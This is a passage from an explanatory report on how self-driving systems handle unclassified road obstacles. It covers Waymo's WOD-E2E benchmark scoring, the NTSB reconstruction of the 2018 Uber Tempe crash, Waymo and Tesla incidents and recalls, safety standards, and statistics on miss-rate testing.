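
### Driving models without an object list

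An *end-to-end* driving model produces a path directly from sensor data. It does not have to pass a list of objects to a planner, so an object can't be lost just because it has no class. A *vision-language-action* model adds a language model, which may have learned what a mattress is from ordinary text and photographs. It can also write out its reasoning before choosing a path.

Unknown recall requires a box labelled "unknown", and an end-to-end model may not produce any boxes, so a tester may be unable to measure it. The tester can check whether the path avoids the mattress, but a good path does not prove that the model detected it, because the model may have just followed the car in front. Most training data is also ordinary driving. At the rate Waymo found, 10,000 km of recordings contain about 3 km of rare situations, and only some of those involve objects on the road.

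Developers still use explicit checks. According to the profile published with the transcripts of the Tesla talks, Elluswamy has since described Full Self-Driving as an end-to-end network that can still be probed for its three-dimensional understanding of the scene. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pairs the company's Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks. In June 2026, NVIDIA described the surrounding software as rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking, that stay within defined limits. An object that the driving model ignores could therefore still trigger the brakes if the emergency system does not rely on its own whitelist.

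### Waymo's dataset of rare situations

Waymo built WOD-E2E to test end-to-end models on the rare situations its search found. Xu and colleagues split the dataset's 4,021 eight-camera clips into 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. *Foreign Object Debris*, one of the largest of the dataset's 11 categories, includes animals, large boxes, glass and metal on the road, but also floods, roadside fires and badly damaged surfaces.

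Some earlier tests calculate collisions from the labelled positions of everything around the car. Xu and colleagues consider this impractical for new or hard-to-detect objects, such as a flock of birds. They had people rate possible paths instead. For each clip, the raters chose three paths covering the next five seconds and gave each a score from 0 to 10. The *rater feedback score* compares the model's path with these three:

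score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the model's distance from the rated path divided by a tolerance. The software calculates d separately along the road and sideways and uses the larger value. At speeds of 40 km/h or more, the tolerances are 4 metres along the road and 1 metre sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. The final score is the average of the best matches at the two times, with a minimum of 4.

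These tolerances are too wide to show whether a car hits a small obstacle. Suppose the raters give 10 points to a path that stops after five seconds, 5 metres short of a mattress. A model's path that is 3 metres too far along after three seconds and 7 metres after five also scores 10, although it ends 2 metres beyond the near edge of the mattress. The minimum score of 4 also hides bad results, since a path straight over the mattress would score 4 even if the raters gave it 2.

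Xu and colleagues list these results from the 2025 challenge:

| Model | Type | Rater feedback score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Vision-language | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | Vision-language | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | Vision-language | 7.56 |
| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | 7.54 |

All three vision-language models write out their reasoning and build on the same language model, Qwen2.5, but Poutine has the best result and another of the three has the second worst. Language alone therefore does not explain Poutine's lead. Xu and colleagues attribute much of that lead to training that rewarded a high rater feedback score, whereas AutoVLA's training rewarded a small distance from the recorded path.

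Image resolution may matter more than model type for detecting debris. Waymo's baseline combines all eight camera images into a single image of 768 by 768 pixels, which leaves about 74,000 pixels per camera. If each camera had the Cityscapes camera's field of view, the 20 cm box at 100 metres would be less than one pixel high.

The test is also *open-loop*, meaning the model's path does not affect what happens next in the clip. It therefore does not show what would happen after a model brakes late. Xu and colleagues give no separate scores for the debris category, so even Poutine's 7.99 does not measure how often it would avoid an object on the road.

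## Judging fitness for the road from crashes, recalls and safety rules

Since the companies publish no detection rates for unclassified objects, the best public evidence about their vehicles comes from crash investigations and recall filings. To use that evidence, an investigator has to work out which stage of the software failed. With a mattress in the lane, there are four possibilities:

- **Not sensed:** the software registers nothing in the lane.
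- **Misclassified:** it detects something but gives it the wrong label, and may then predict the wrong movement.
- **Judged harmless:** it detects the mattress but treats it as something the car can safely hit.
- **Planned badly:** it has the right information about the mattress, but the planner chooses a bad path.

A crash is an unknown-object failure only if the object fitted none of the software's classes and this contributed to the crash. None of the incidents below clearly meets that test, although some collisions with gates and chains might.

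### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian labelled "other"

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software could label an object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never labelled her as a pedestrian.

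| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
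| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changing labels mattered because the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. Two positions recorded a second apart are enough to calculate a pedestrian's speed and direction. If the software deletes the first position, it can't calculate either.

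The software then used a typical goal for the new label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around the supposedly stationary object to the right, the direction the woman was walking.

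At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around the pedestrian, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than the design allowed. The software suppressed braking for one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to take over, but it did not warn the operator. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the design allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision entirely. Because it could not, the software planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 63 km/h when it hit her.

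Pedestrian was a known class, so the software misclassified the pedestrian and then predicted and planned badly. The crash also shows that an "unknown" label can make things worse if the planner handles it badly. When the software first classified her as "other", the car was about 100 metres away, travelling at 72 km/h. With the half-second delay and dry-road braking assumed earlier, it could have stopped in about 38 metres. The software needed to keep tracking her movement regardless of how it classified her.

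Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. These results support having a second braking system, although the simulations assumed ideal sensors. They don't necessarily support a system that brakes without classifying objects, because Volvo's recognises pedestrians.

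The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by a mobile phone, and it listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes and to brake hard even when braking can only reduce the force of an impact. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have recognised the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019).

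### A utility pole, gates and chains

Manufacturers in the United States describe safety defects in *Part 573* reports to NHTSA. These reports are much less detailed than an NTSB investigation. In the ones described here, Waymo left the cause field blank or marked it "not reported".

In May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that together could lead to such a collision:

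1. The pole stood within the road boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception software gave it a "low damage score".
3. It was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

Waymo did not define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how harmful a collision would be. The car's software had therefore detected the pole but rated it as harmless. A better detector of unknown objects would not necessarily have helped, since poles are common enough to be one of the 19 Cityscapes classes. Waymo updated the software and the map for all 672 recalled vehicles. The map update added the missing road edges, which the planner could use to stay clear of a pole even if the damage score was wrong.

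The second recall involved more collisions but a less certain cause. NHTSA asked Waymo about seven collisions with gates or chains between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. None caused injuries. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to how the software detected the barriers "or" how it responded to them. The filing does not rule out that the software missed some chains, which are thin and may return few laser points, or that it detected a gate and expected it to open.

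Waymo stated that a software version released in November 2024 "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions, but gave no collision rate from before or after the release. The update did not reach all 1,212 vehicles until 26 December. The last reported collision was on 11 December, and the filing does not indicate whether that car already had the new software.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

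In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly entered construction zones on freeways. Ordinary road equipment, mainly cones and signs, marked these zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past signs closing a ramp, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between cones into closed lanes.

Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, which is a planning error, or may have failed to recognise the construction zone. Recognising a zone requires more than detecting each cone. A row of cones can close a lane even if a car would fit between them, and an occupancy grid would correctly mark the gaps as empty.

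The remedy included a software update and covered recognition, priorities and speed. The updated software slows the car when it may be in a construction zone, and Waymo also expanded the help available from remote staff. All the affected vehicles had the update by 29 June, but Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

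The new recall covered 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The June update may have reduced the number of incidents, but there is no way to tell without knowing how far the vehicles drove before and after it.

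A separate recall in May 2026 concerned how cars respond to a hazard after detecting it. Waymo acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that, on faster roads, a car could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down without stopping.

### The Tesla Robotaxi and the bollards

A passenger's video published in August 2026 shows a Tesla Model Y in Austin with nobody in the driver's seat, inside a corner area closed to traffic by flexible plastic posts. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ rams through bollards weeks after ‘impeccable’ claim* (2026) describes how the car stopped, moved forward and back, waited and then pushed through the posts. Nobody was hurt. Street View images show that the posts had been there since at least February 2024.

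Accounts of the cause differ. Electrek concludes that the car detected the posts, because it stopped for them several times, and blames the way the car interpreted the road layout and its decision to drive on. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* (2026) blames a failure to recognise that the corner was closed. Both could be right, since the car might have missed the closure when it turned in and detected the posts only once it was stuck. TechRadar's *Tesla's Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* draws on the same video and on Electrek, so it is not independent evidence.

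The video does not show what the software detected or whether a remote operator was involved. Remote operation is a real possibility because a Tesla operator had driven a Robotaxi into a tree stump in Houston in May while trying to get it out of a dead end (Electrek, *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, 2026). The repeated stops make bad planning more likely than a complete failure to sense the posts. But none of the accounts cites vehicle data or an official finding, so the incident should not count as an unknown-object failure.

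### What the safety rules ask for

**ISO 21448**, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as a working network that labels a mattress as road. It divides driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to make known hazardous scenarios safe enough and search for unknown ones, for example through road tests and varied simulations. The standard sets no maximum miss rate, so developers choose their own targets and have to justify them.

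An unknown scenario differs from an unknown object. A mattress on a motorway is a known scenario once a developer has thought of it, even if the network has no mattress class. In the Tempe crash, pedestrians were a known class, but the design did not account for them crossing away from a crosswalk.

**UL 4600**, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. It does not prescribe a detection rate either. The developer must also keep checking whether the argument holds once the vehicles are on the road. If a safety case assumed that the cars reliably stop for gates, for example, 16 collisions in two years would be evidence against it.

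UN Regulation 157 is more specific. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. The system must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or "a blocked lane of travel", and the last of these comes close to a duty to detect obstacles of unspecified type. In the track tests, the car must avoid targets that represent a car, a motorcycle, a pedestrian and a blocked lane, as well as a target only partly in the lane. But the regulation does not fix the size or shape of the blocking object, so a car that stops for a wide barrier may still fail to detect a 20 cm box.

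**EU Regulation 2022/1426** sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles. These vehicles must detect and respond to obstacles such as debris and lost cargo. The tests check for collisions with objects that block the lane and for needless emergency braking before objects the car can drive over, such as a manhole cover or a small branch. Testing for both errors matters because a car could avoid the collisions by braking for everything.

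The newest UN text on automated driving systems, which a working party approved in January 2026, relies more on the manufacturer's overall safety process. It combines a safety case and an audit of the company's safety management with track tests, road tests and monitoring after approval. It can therefore cover many more situations than a fixed list of test targets, but the result depends heavily on how good the manufacturer's evidence is and how closely the authorities examine it.

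### How many encounters without a miss?

Suppose a car misses a share p of the obstacles it encounters, and its errors are independent. The probability of detecting all of n obstacles is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, a tester needs enough encounters without a miss for this probability to fall to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

| Miss rate to rule out | Encounters needed, with no miss |
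|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single miss raises the number of encounters required for a 1% limit from 299 to 473. An encounter is one approach to one obstacle, so 20 frames of a box from the same approach count as one encounter. An encounter is a success only if the car detects the obstacle early enough to avoid it.

The same formula gives the lowest limit on the miss rate that a perfect result on a benchmark could support:

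| Test | Number of trials | Limit after a perfect result |
|---|---|---|
| Five track runs | 5 | 45% |
| Kinds of object in RoadObstacle21 | 31 | 9.2% |
| STU test recordings | 51 | 5.7% |
| Obstacles in RoadObstacle21 | 388 | 0.8% |
| Boxed objects in CODA | 5,937 | 0.05% |

A system could stop successfully five times on a test track and still miss almost half of all such obstacles. For RoadObstacle21, the upper limit on the miss rate depends on what counts as a trial. If a method tends to find or miss all objects of the same kind, 31 is the more realistic number of trials. CODA is large enough to support a low limit, but many of its objects resemble familiar classes, so that limit would not apply to strange debris. Current methods are also far from perfect.

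Driving on roads can provide more encounters, but slowly. Suppose that once every 10,000 km, a car meets an obstacle it has to avoid. Ruling out a miss rate of 0.1% would then take about 30 million km without a miss. According to Electrek, Elluswamy told investors in July 2026 that Tesla's unsupervised Robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents". At the assumed rate, that distance would include about 61 encounters, enough to rule out a miss rate above about 5%. Waymo's cars have driven more than 220 million miles, which would include at least 35,000 encounters, but they used many versions of the software, and a result for one version may not hold for the next.

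A long test distance can also give false reassurance if it includes few of the situations that matter. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the company's records from September 2016 onwards list no earlier collision with a pedestrian in autonomous mode. Treating each trip as an independent trial would put the risk of such a collision below about 1 in 17,000 per trip. But the NTSB does not say on how many of those trips someone crossed in front of the car at night, away from a crosswalk, pushing a bicycle.
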